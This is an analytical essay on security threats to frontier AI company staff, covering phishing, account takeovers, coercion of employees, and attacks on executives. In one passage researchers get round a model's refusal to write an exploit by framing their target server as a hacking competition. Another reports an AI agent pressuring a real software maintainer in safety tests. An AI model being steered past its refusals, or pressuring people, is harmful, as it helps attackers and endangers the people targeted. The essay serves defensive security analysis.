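OpenAI reported in *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) that a group it called SweetSpecter, which it suspected of being based in China, had emailed its employees at both their personal and work addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file named "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the shortcut inside would have seen a list of plausible error messages while the SugarGh0st malware installed itself. OpenAI contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their work inboxes. It also banned ChatGPT accounts that the group had used for reconnaissance and technical help.

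The two reports probably describe the same campaign, although Proofpoint did not name the organisation. The lure was well chosen because someone at OpenAI might reasonably help a confused user. The attackers also sent it to personal addresses, which gave them a second chance to reach staff without passing through the company's filters.

Fake job interviews are another way to get an engineer to run malicious code. In a long-running campaign that researchers call Contagious Interview and link to North Korea, attackers pose as recruiters and send software developers a coding test with malware hidden in it. Most publicly described targets work in cryptocurrency or web development, not at frontier AI companies. But the method would easily transfer to AI engineers, who receive many genuine offers and expect coding tests. A candidate is also unlikely to ask their current employer's security team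 whether an interview looks suspicious. In guidance published on Mondaq, Steptoe advises companies to train staff and contractors regularly to recognise and report suspicious recruitment requests.

So far, attackers have used cloned voices mainly against people outside AI companies. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, then trying to get recipients to follow a link that would compromise their personal accounts. Hours of podcast interviews with an AI company executive provide more than enough audio to clone that person's voice convincingly.

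Hijackers have taken over social media accounts belonging to OpenAI and its staff, apparently for money. They used the X account of Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, to promote a fake cryptocurrency in June 2023, and did the same with OpenAI's press account in September 2024. A spy could instead use such an account to send private messages to other researchers, who would have little reason to doubt the sender.

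### Account theft without a phishing message

On 25 July 2026 three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron took over ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees, none of whom had to click on anything. According to Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), the team started with OpenAI's community forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. The forum used an outdated library to process uploaded images in one format. A specially made image could exploit a memory error in that library and run the attackers' code on the forum's server.

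OpenAI let people sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a misconfiguration in that login system allowed anyone who controlled the forum to enter its active members' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One employee had linked Codex to OpenAI's private code store, so the researchers told Codex to propose a harmless change there as proof, and then stopped. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that email and Slack, the workplace messaging service, could have been exposed in the same way where employees had connected them.

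The employees could not have prevented this by being more careful about messages. A hardware key would probably not have helped either, because the attack began after they had logged in. They could have limited the damage by not linking work tools to an account they also used on a public forum, but few people would expect a help forum to expose their employer's code.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. It told CBS News that it had narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. The company paid Hacktron $6,500. It said the payment covered only the flaw on OpenAI's side and that its bug bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also said that its main code repository does not contain model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere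 under stricter controls.

AI did much of the technical work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw but could not produce an attack that worked with a standard memory protection switched on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and by the next morning it had succeeded. The new model refused to write an attack on a remote server, so Hacktron disguised its own test server as a hacking competition. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, told CBS News that the work would have taken him two to three months alone but took the team less than three days. That is his own estimate, and Hacktron sells security services, but the model release dates make a large speed-up believable.

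A few months later, Anthropic also had an intrusion. In early October, Cathedral Systems, a start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. The news became public later that month. Anthropic said Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to get into Anthropic's own software before they turned to business tools made by other companies. Cathedral said its AI agents found a way in through those tools in under 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reported that Cathedral claimed to have reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

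Anthropic confirmed a narrower version, saying Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights, customers' messages or the models' replies. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. According to Inc. Russia's summary of Washington Post reporting, Anthropic took the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed repairs, and there was no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

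The two companies still disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the testing programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, but it also has a commercial interest in alarming people, since it sells security services and recently won contracts with three federal agencies. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious, while several researchers quoted in Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* blamed a basic failing in outside software rather than a sophisticated AI attack. Both views can be right, because if a basic failing was enough, a foreign intelligence service would not have needed a sophisticated attack.

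Even the limited set of systems that Anthropic describes could help someone target its employees. A recruiter could use salary and job-offer records to identify people who may feel underpaid, and a meeting transcript would help someone write a message that sounds as though it came from a colleague. Internal chat is useful for the same reason. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's messaging system and took details about the company's technology. OpenAI told staff that April, but the intrusion became public only in July 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI says the hacker reached only channels open to the whole company, but an outsider could still learn from those channels who works with whom and how they talk.

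### What a click rate measures

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran one of the best controlled tests of AI-written spear phishing, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They divided 101 participants into four groups. The first group received generic phishing emails, and the second received emails written by human experts. For the third, an AI system searched the web for information about each person, built a profile and wrote the email without human help. The fourth received AI-written emails that a person could correct before sending.

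| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The AI system gathered accurate and useful information in 88 per cent of cases and produced a wrong profile for 4 per cent of participants. Personalised emails clearly worked much better than generic ones. The tie between AI and experts is less certain. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 25 people, so a result of 54 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either side. The models are also more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

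The more important result may be that automation saves labour. An expert can research only a few people a day, while an automated system can write to every engineer named on a company's papers.

The click rate in a phishing test depends as much on the email as on the people who receive it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports on ten simulated phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. A message about updating an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, while one about a change to the holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8 per cent. A company can therefore get a low click rate by choosing an unappealing test email, even if its staff are poorly trained. In the study, training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

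In most attacks, a recipient who clicks must still enter a password or open a file before losing an account, and at Cloudflare even entering the password was not enough. The AgentForger flaw is an exception because it required little more than a click. Neither experiment tested staff at frontier AI companies, who may be more suspicious than average or may receive more unusual emails from strangers.

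A low click rate can also be falsely reassuring, because an attacker usually needs only one victim. If ten employees receive a message and each has an independent 12 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72 per cent. If each has a 54 per cent chance, at least one click is almost certain. Measuring how quickly someone first reports the message would be more useful, since an early report lets the security team block the link and cancel sessions for everyone else.

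### Personal devices, families and home addresses

Even at a frontier AI company that requires hardware keys at work, an engineer's personal email may be protected only by a reused password. The cheapest remedy is to give each employee two hardware keys for their own accounts, one as a spare, and help them turn off account recovery by text message. Google's free Advanced Protection Program requires a passkey or hardware key and makes account recovery harder to abuse. Personal email should come first, because anyone who controls it can reset the passwords to most other accounts.

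Work should also stay off personal devices. The LastPass attackers used an employee's home computer, and the Okta case shows why staff shouldn't use personal browser profiles on work laptops. Apps can also store more on a device than people expect. In July 2024 an engineer noticed that ChatGPT's Mac app was storing conversations as unencrypted text, which malware on the same computer could have read. Fortune reported that OpenAI fixed this. Staff who need a phone for both work and family could carry a second, company-managed one. Those at high risk can also turn on Apple's Lockdown Mode, which disables some features that sophisticated spyware exploits.

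Relatives need help too, as the texts to Cloudflare employees' families showed. A partner's account may share a photo library, a password vault or a calendar with the employee, and a child may install games on the computer a parent uses to check email. Companies could offer hardware keys and a security helpline to the whole household without monitoring the family's devices. To guard against cloned voices, a family can agree to hang up on any urgent request for money or codes and call back on a number they already have.

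Removing a home address from the internet is harder. Consumer Reports tested this in *Data Defense* (2024) with 32 volunteers and 13 people-search sites, which sell addresses, phone numbers and the names of relatives. Manual requests removed 70 per cent of the listings within a week. Paid removal services had removed between 6 and 68 per cent after four months, and the more expensive services did not reliably remove more. A company that buys such a service for its staff should check the results itself, repeatedly, because brokers often collect the same details again.

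Since January 2026, Californians, including many AI employees, have had a stronger option, a free state website that sends one deletion request to every registered data broker. Brokers had to start processing these requests on 1 August 2026 and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. The law doesn't cover public records, however, so a property deed can still connect an engineer's name to a house. Some people avoid this by buying through a trust, but that only works if they arrange it before the purchase, and it doesn't remove copies of an old address that brokers outside the scheme have already sold.

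## How can an employee be forced to cooperate?

An attacker can use an employee's home address and a list of their relatives to write a phishing email or to frighten the employee. Such intimidation is a form of coercion, and it becomes extortion when the attacker demands money, information or access in return for not carrying out the threat.

A threat works only if the employee believes that the attacker can carry it out and that giving in will prevent it. People seem to be coerced into spying fairly rarely. Katherine Herbig's studies of Americans caught spying since 1947, written for a US Defense Department research centre, attribute only a few cases to coercion and far more to money. But her data would miss someone who gave in once to protect a child and told nobody.

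### What an attacker can threaten

In 1954 Soviet intelligence photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men and threatened to expose him. Sex between men was a crime in both countries, so he could not ask his employer for help without risking his job and his freedom. He passed naval secrets to the Soviet Union until his arrest in 1962. Much of the KGB's hold over him came from the punishment he would have faced in Britain, so the same photographs would be less useful against someone whose employer had already promised not to dismiss staff who report blackmail. Attackers can get compromising material from a honey trap or a hacked phone, and they can now also fake it with AI.

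Debt more often tempts an employee to accept an offer than gives an attacker a way to threaten them. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of American agents to Moscow from 1985, blamed the money troubles that followed the breakdown of his marriage. An attacker can also create a debt by lending an employee money, then demanding it back when the employee can least afford to repay it. Senior AI researchers are generally well paid, but support contractors and data labellers often aren't. A confidential hardship loan from the company would cost little compared with the value of what a desperate employee could give away.

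Immigration status makes other threats worse. In the United States, workers on an H-1B visa, which is for skilled foreign staff, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. Someone who threatens to get such an employee dismissed is therefore also threatening to uproot their family. The employee's home government can also apply pressure by refusing to renew their passport. Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political rights, reported in 2024 that at least 55 governments restrict the movement of people they consider a threat, including by withholding documents. A company could reduce this pressure by promising to keep sponsoring an employee while it investigates a reported threat, and by paying for an independent immigration lawyer.

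Criminals who steal data usually threaten the organisation that held it, but they can also threaten the people it describes. In 2020, patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, received emails demanding €200 in bitcoin within a day, or €500 after that, to keep their therapy notes private. An attacker who wanted access to an AI company could threaten an employee in the same way and demand a login instead of money. The data could come from the employee's doctor, lawyer or dating app rather than from the company.

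Threats of violence need the least preparation because the attacker doesn't have to find a secret or a debt, and they also work on people who have nothing to hide. But they are more likely to bring in the police, and an employee who has done nothing wrong can report them without confessing to anything.

### Relatives abroad

Many AI researchers have family in countries whose governments could use those relatives to pressure them. MacroPolo, a US think tank, estimated that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States. The figure roughly indicates how many people a foreign government could try to pressure, but it is no reason to doubt their loyalty.

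Governments threaten relatives as part of transnational repression, which means reaching across borders to silence or punish people who have left. The FBI includes threatening or detaining family members in the home country in its list of transnational repression methods. Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy (2022) call this "proxy punishment" in *Going after the family*, a study of Middle Eastern diasporas. Freedom House counted 1,219 physical incidents of transnational repression by 48 governments between 2014 and 2024, but these are direct attacks such as assaults, detentions and unlawful deportations. The count excludes most threats to relatives at home, so it is a poor measure of how common those threats are.

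In 2017, people working for the Chinese government brought the elderly father of a former Chinese official to New Jersey to persuade his son to return to China. A jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over the scheme in 2023, and President Trump later pardoned one of them. The Independent's *Arrest of Saudi for lying to FBI shows kingdom's reach in US* described a wider American investigation into online harassment of Saudi dissidents and their relatives.

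An exit ban stops someone from leaving a country. In its 2023 travel advice for China, the US State Department warned that the authorities had used such bans to make the banned person's relatives return from abroad. *Exit Bans When Doing Business in China* (Carr and Wroldsen, 2022) identified 128 cases involving foreigners between 1995 and 2019. Two American siblings who flew to China in 2018 could not leave for more than three years while the authorities sought the return of their father, a former bank executive accused of fraud. The siblings said he had cut ties with the family years earlier. If so, the authorities were pressuring people who had no influence over him.

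These cases mostly concern dissidents, fugitives and people in business disputes. None shows a state threatening a frontier AI employee's relatives to get company secrets. The closest AI example concerns a Chinese company's own staff. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company's parent held their passports. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it in the West, because an employee who spoke out might put the relative in more danger.

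States could also use the same people for repression and for acquiring technology. The US Department of Justice announced indictments accusing two foreign nationals of both stalking a US resident over his speech and conspiring to smuggle American military technology to China.

An AI company has little power to protect an employee's parents in another country. It can help staff plan family visits somewhere safer and ask its own government to raise a threat with that country's government. Taking sensitive work away from everyone with relatives abroad would punish people for threats they may never receive, and would give those who are threatened a reason to hide it.

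### The surveillance of Palantir employees

On 30 October 2026 US authorities arrested Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian accused of watching and following a technology company's employees for Russia. Court papers do not name the company, but unnamed sources identified it to Bloomberg and Reuters as Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Palantir did not respond to a request for comment, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*. Palantir is not a frontier AI company, but its staff also build systems that governments use for national security.

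On 3 September a silver Lexus followed a woman for nearly 50 kilometres after she left the company's office in Palo Alto and drove towards San Francisco. It kept following her when she changed her route and turned into a shop's car park. The driver left only after she called the emergency number and reached a police patrol. Another employee reported that the same car had followed her the day before. These details come from an FBI agent's sworn statement, as summarised in Defence24's *Palantir targeted by Russian intelligence*. Police traced the rental car to D'iu, who told them on 4 September that he had wanted to ask the woman on a date.

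The FBI says D'iu later described being recruited through Telegram and receiving $15,000 in cash on three occasions. His contacts allegedly told him to photograph employees' laptop screens at a café and to leave his own laptop near the office so they could try to collect data from people nearby. The published papers do not say whether they obtained any. His contacts also sent him "target packages" (Martin, 2026, *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*), which listed employees' relatives, careers and home addresses and assessed the employees' "strengths and weaknesses". One of the packages covered an executive.

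D'iu's alleged tasks included posing as a food delivery driver and knocking on doors to check who lived there. When FBI agents searched his home on 8 October, they found a notebook with ten addresses, at least five of which matched the homes of company employees.

The press accounts of the court papers do not mention any demand to an employee. Someone choosing a threat would want to know about a target's family and weaknesses, but so would someone planning a friendly approach or a phishing email. Craig Missakian, the top federal prosecutor in San Francisco, described a state-sponsored operation to "target and harass" employees because their company had helped Ukraine. If he is right, frightening staff may have been one of the aims. Limiting what each employee can access would not help much against intimidation, because the attacker would not need anything from them.

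The indictment, filed on 17 November, contains four counts: conspiracy to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as one without notifying the attorney general, interstate stalking, and identity document fraud. D'iu faces up to 21 years in prison if convicted on every count. He pleaded not guilty to all four on 24 November and remained in custody, according to court papers obtained by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The court set the next hearing for 17 December.

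To convict D'iu as a foreign agent, prosecutors must show he agreed to act under the direction or control of a foreign government. According to Defence24, the public papers do not name a Russian intelligence service. The FBI agent relied on how the contacts recruited and instructed D'iu, and on the choice of target. The anonymous Telegram contacts reportedly told D'iu he was working for "the motherland", but anyone could have said that. The stalking charge is also difficult because the whole chase took place inside California. Prosecutors are relying on D'iu's journeys from Mexico and between California and Nevada, and must also prove he travelled with an unlawful purpose, such as harassing or intimidating someone.

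### Bank staff and tiger kidnapping

In a tiger kidnapping, criminals take a hostage to make someone else commit a crime for them. They typically hold a bank employee's family overnight and send the employee to work in the morning to fetch cash. The name refers to the way the criminals stalk their victims beforehand.

Ireland has better records of this crime than anyone has of coercion at AI companies. The justice minister told parliament in March 2010 that police had recorded one incident in 2005, two in 2006, three in 2007, one in 2008, six in 2009 and one so far in 2010 (Oireachtas, 2010). One member of parliament had claimed that there was almost one a week. People can greatly overestimate how often even a dramatic crime with several witnesses happens, which is a reason to be cautious about guesses at the number of hidden spies.

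In the largest of these robberies, on 27 February 2009, a gang held a junior Bank of Ireland employee's girlfriend and two other people hostage and sent the employee to the bank's cash centre in Dublin. He loaded four large laundry bags of money into his car and drove away, apparently unchallenged. The police learned of the kidnapping only after the money had gone. The Independent put the loss at €7 million and reported that the authorities were angry because the bank had not followed procedures introduced after earlier incidents.

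So the bank had a protocol, but it failed on the day. An employee whose girlfriend has a gun pointed at her may not care about the protocol, and his colleagues may not want to be responsible for her death. In another case, National Irish Bank itself agreed to open a safe at a Dublin branch and not to notify the police while a gang held an employee's family, according to the Irish Examiner's *Bank agreed to open safe after employee's family were held hostage*. Senior police officers were reportedly angry that nobody had told them.

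The banks responded partly by reducing what a frightened employee could hand over. The Irish Times' *'Tiger' kidnapping measures agreed* reported that banks would limit staff access to large sums of cash, hoping this would help them follow the protocol. The police also met the banks regularly to discuss how to prevent and respond to these crimes.

Cash was still vulnerable on its way to the banks. On 4 January 2010, armed men took a security company employee hostage at home with his mother and niece. He collected money from a delivery van outside a bank and left it where they told him to, according to the Irish police statement *Robbery and abduction at Irishtown, Dublin on the 4/1/10* (Garda Síochána, 2010). O'Keeffe's *AIB to beef up cash security after repeated garda warnings* reported that, after those warnings, Allied Irish Banks began moving to a system in which guards could not get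 at the cash they delivered to machines.

Taking away an employee's power to comply can protect them, but only if the attacker knows about it beforehand. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that someone who visibly cannot give in is a poor target for threats. This is why banks put up signs saying that staff cannot open the safe without a delay. A gang that discovers the delay after taking hostages may hurt someone out of anger or disbelief.

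Alerting the police early can also stop a gang from getting the ransom. In Kilkenny in November 2009, a gang took a bank employee's wife hostage and demanded €3 million. Detectives were alerted and the gang got nothing, according to *Ronan's terrifying ordeal* (2009), a report by the Irish sports site Hogan Stand, which covered the story because the employee was a former hurling star. One success does not prove that calling the police is always safer for the hostages. The public figures also end too early to show whether the banks' new limits reduced kidnappings.

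### Gangs that bribe or threaten employees

Extortion gangs have more often tried to bribe employees than to coerce them. In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada $1 million to install malicious software, so that his group could steal data and demand a ransom. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and then met Kriuchkov again under the FBI's direction. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021. Refusing was easier for this employee than it would have been for someone whose partner was held hostage, because it did not put anyone he loved in danger.

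Smaller bribes can work on people with less to lose. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customer data, then demanded $20 million from the company. Coinbase refused to pay and instead offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. An AI company that outsources customer support may be vulnerable to the same kind of bribery.

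Some gangs apply pressure when persuasion fails. In 2025, people claiming to represent the Medusa ransomware gang offered the BBC journalist Joe Tidy a share of any ransom if he let them into the BBC's network. When he stalled, they flooded his phone with login requests, hoping he would approve one by mistake. He alerted the BBC's security team, which sensibly cut off his access as a precaution, but this meant that reporting the attack temporarily made it harder for him to work.

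Microsoft reported in 2023 that Octo Tempest, a group of English-speaking extortionists, had in rare cases used employees' home addresses and relatives' names, along with threats of violence, to demand company logins. One message said a gunman would come to the employee's house if the login didn't arrive within 20 minutes. The sender could have been bluffing from thousands of miles away, but the employee had no quick way to find out. In UK AI Security Institute tests in July 2026, an AI agent put pressure on a real software maintainer, which suggests that attackers could automate some of this work.

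### What carries over to AI staff

The most useful lesson from the banks is to limit what one person can hand over and to publicize that limit. If moving model weights requires two people and a delay, a gang gains much less by threatening one engineer. The size of the weights also helps, because hostage-takers would have to hold a family while the employee copied terabytes of data, which would give the police more time to find them.

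These limits cannot stop a researcher from explaining an idea over the phone, so companies have to rely more on early reports to protect algorithmic insights.

Coercion by a spy may also last much longer than a tiger kidnapping, which is usually over within a day and leaves the gang with no further use for the employee. A spy who gets one secret may want next month's secrets as well, and can use the first disclosure to demand them. The Irish police could look for a family held in Dublin, but American police cannot free a relative detained by a foreign government. An employee in that position may know that nobody at their company or in their own government can end the threat.

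Stolen weights could do far more harm than stolen cash, and arresting the thief would not get them back. The company's interests may therefore conflict with the employee's. A bank can give up €300,000 to save a family, but an AI company might refuse to hand over a model that could help people build weapons, even with a hostage's life at stake. Staff who expect the company to refuse may try to deal with the attacker alone. A company should therefore decide what it would do to protect a hostage, and explain this to staff, before anyone is in danger.

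Criminals can also spend cash immediately, but they can do little with stolen weights or training methods without a buyer or a lot of computers. The bank cases are therefore a better guide to criminal threats against people who control money or customer accounts.

### The employee's choice

An employee facing a threat can refuse and tell nobody, comply, or report it. A simple model shows why a loyal person might comply. It rates how bad each outcome would be for the employee, in arbitrary units. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

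Suppose the threatened harm would be a loss of 100 for the employee, who thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of happening if they refuse and tell no one. Their expected loss, the loss multiplied by its probability, is then 50. If they comply, they face a 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 200, plus a loss of 10 from a guilty conscience, for an expected loss of 30. If they report the threat, the chance of the harm falls to 30 per cent, but they expect to lose 20 in career or status, so the expected loss is again 50.

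| Choice | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and tell nobody | 50% × 100 = 50 | 50% × 100 = 50 |
| Comply | 10% × 200 + 10 = 30 | 10% × 200 + 10 = 30 |
| Report | 30% × 100 + 20 = 50 | 10% × 100 + 2 = 12 |

Without protection, an employee loses least by complying. Suppose the company and the police can cut the chance of harm after a report to 10 per cent, and the company can reduce the career loss to 2. Reporting then has an expected loss of 12 and becomes the best choice.

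With these numbers, neither improvement is enough alone. If only the chance of harm falls, the employee's total loss from reporting is 10 + 20 = 30, the same as from complying. If only the career loss falls, the total is 30 + 2 = 32, so complying is still slightly better for the employee. A company that hires guards but sidelines everyone who reports a threat could therefore spend a lot of money without changing anyone's decision. A company that promises to protect careers but does nothing for families could fail in the same way.

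Harsher punishment is a poor substitute for protection. If the penalty for complying doubled to 400, the expected loss from complying would rise to 50. Without protection, all three choices would then carry the same expected loss, and the employee would have no more reason to report than to keep quiet.

Punishment also makes it harder for an employee to stop complying after giving in once. Suppose they would receive the full penalty of 200 if they confessed. Even with good protection, reporting would now leave them 12 + 200 = 212 worse off, while complying again would leave them about 30 worse off. The company would have to reduce the penalty for confessing to less than 18 to make reporting the better option. It might reasonably refuse to do that for someone who had handed over model weights, but it would then probably get few confessions.

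The calculation also assumes that the attacker makes only one demand. If the employee expected two, with a loss of 30 from complying with each, the total loss would be 60. Reporting, with a loss of 50, would then be better even without protection. Companies could therefore tell staff that attackers often make another demand of people who give in.

Real people would not calculate like this. Someone who has 20 minutes to answer a death threat may do whatever seems likely to keep their child alive for the next hour, and many parents would refuse to weigh a child's safety against a career at all. The employee also can't know the probabilities, and the attacker will try to make the threat look more certain than it is. The calculation includes only the employee's own penalty and guilt for handing over an AI model, and omits the harm to other people, which could affect millions.

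An employee who distrusts the company may also comply with a threat even when the company's protection works. Suppose the company has cut the chance of harm after a report to 10 per cent, but the employee still believes it is 30 per cent. Even if they expect to lose only 2 in career or status, they expect to lose 32 in total by reporting, so they comply. To change that belief, the company would have to show staff how it has treated people who reported threats before, as far as it can without identifying them.

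## Who protects AI staff from violence, and should the state?

A company can promise to keep its employees safe only if someone can protect them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had guards at his San Francisco home when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at it on 10 April 2026. Security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). Most of his employees probably have no guards at home, although data brokers sell their addresses too.

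### The attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's offices

Federal prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. He allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home at about 3:30 a.m., setting fire to the top of a driveway gate, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. Less than an hour later he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

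Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document headed "Your Last Warning". Prosecutors say he wrote the document and emailed a version to his former college the same day. In it he argued against AI, admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join his movement. He also called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed their purported names and addresses. The prosecutors' announcement did not say whether the addresses were correct. The arrest did not remove the danger to the people listed, because anyone else who obtained the document could act on it.

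The federal complaint, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) filed on 13 April, has two counts. The first, damaging property with explosives, carries between five and 20 years in prison. The second, possessing an unregistered firearm, carries up to ten years. This charge probably refers to the Molotov cocktail, since the federal definition of a firearm also covers firebombs, though some news reports took it to mean a gun.

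California prosecutors have brought eight charges of their own. Two are for attempted murder, one of Altman and one of the security guard at his house, KVIA reported. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). As of that report in May, officials had not said whether Altman was at home during the attack.

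Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blames an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, rejected that account in the spring, saying there was no evidence of mental illness. The court has since heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, in which a court suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now.

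That hearing took place on 8 July. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Neither the state nor the federal case had reached trial by then.

Police have also looked into whether Moreno-Gama had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, cites a San Francisco Chronicle report that a young woman phoned his hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, in far northern California, and returned to the hotel the next day. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend who knew nothing could have made it. Still, the description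 of him as a lone attacker is provisional, even if prosecutors prove everything they allege.

### Individuals and states choose different targets

Someone who attacks out of anger at AI is likely to target a person they know from the news. A foreign state trying to slow a company down would look for people who are hard to replace, and some of them may be researchers the public has never heard of. Guarding only the chief executive therefore makes more sense against angry individuals than against states.

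Individuals can threaten ordinary staff as well. WIRED reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after it received information that a man once associated with the protest group Stop AI wanted to hurt them. The company advised staff to remove their badges and avoid clothes with its logo when they left. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence, and WIRED did not mention an arrest.

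No state is publicly known to have physically attacked an employee of a frontier AI company. The closest case is the alleged surveillance of Palantir staff for Russia, which involved following people, not injuring them. But a state may have killed someone in Iran partly for his work on AI. On 23 March 2026, during the Iran war, an airstrike attributed to the United States and Israel killed Saeed Shamghadri, an associate professor of control engineering, and two of his children at his home in Tehran. Reports conflict over whether he specialised in missiles, air defence or AI.

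Guards may also be much less useful against a state. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's nuclear weapons research, was travelling with armed bodyguards when attackers killed him outside Tehran in November 2020. Iranian officials said the attackers had used a remotely controlled machine gun. A gate and a fire extinguisher were enough at Altman's house, but that was against one person who allegedly brought a bottle of fuel.

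### What guards and police can do

Executive protection usually combines guards, secure drivers and physical changes to the home, such as cameras and a reinforced room. The guards may visit a venue in advance to plan a way out. Threat assessors try to find dangerous people before they attack by examining letters, social media posts and repeated visits to the office.

Threat assessors cannot rely on attackers to send a warning first. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, two researchers working with the US Secret Service, studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent Americans between 1949 and 1996. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. Many had told someone else or written about their plans, so assessors need reports from colleagues and relatives as well as abusive emails.

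Guards protect people partly by taking on the danger themselves. The guard at Altman's house is an alleged victim of attempted murder in the same case. Private guards in California have little more power to arrest people than any other citizen, and they cannot search a suspect's home or obtain phone records.

The police answer emergency calls, investigate threats and may send extra patrols for a while, but they will rarely guard a private person's house for long. American courts generally don't let people sue the police for inadequate protection. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that a Colorado woman had no constitutional right to police enforcement of a restraining order against her estranged husband, who had killed their three daughters after police failed to enforce it. California law also shields public bodies from liability for providing too little police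 protection.

Since July 2024, California has required most employers to have a written plan for preventing violence at work, train staff and log incidents. The rule does not cover employees working from a place of their own choosing, such as home, where an attacker may find them alone. A company can ask a court for a restraining order on an employee's behalf, and the judge can extend it to the employee's household. But someone must first identify the person making the threat, and someone willing to commit arson may not obey the order.

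AI employees also lack some of the privacy rights that other threatened professions have won. After a gunman killed the son of federal judge Esther Salas at their New Jersey home in 2020, Congress gave federal judges a right to have their addresses removed from many websites. An AI researcher named in a document like "Your Last Warning" has no equivalent federal right. California offers stalking victims a substitute postal address, but by the time someone qualifies, the stalker may already know where they live.

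Travel is easier to control. A company can keep itineraries private, arrange a driver, and tell staff to post conference photographs only after they have left the city. Executives find it harder to keep a low profile because public appearances are part of their job. After the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to evoke empathy in people who might otherwise encourage violence against him.

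### What executive protection costs

Listed American companies must report what they spend on personal security for their top executives. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $6.8 million protecting its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in 2023 and about $8.3 million in 2024. Meta spent about $23 million on security for Mark Zuckerberg in 2023: a $14 million allowance for him and his family, and more than $9 million in direct costs at his homes and on personal trips.

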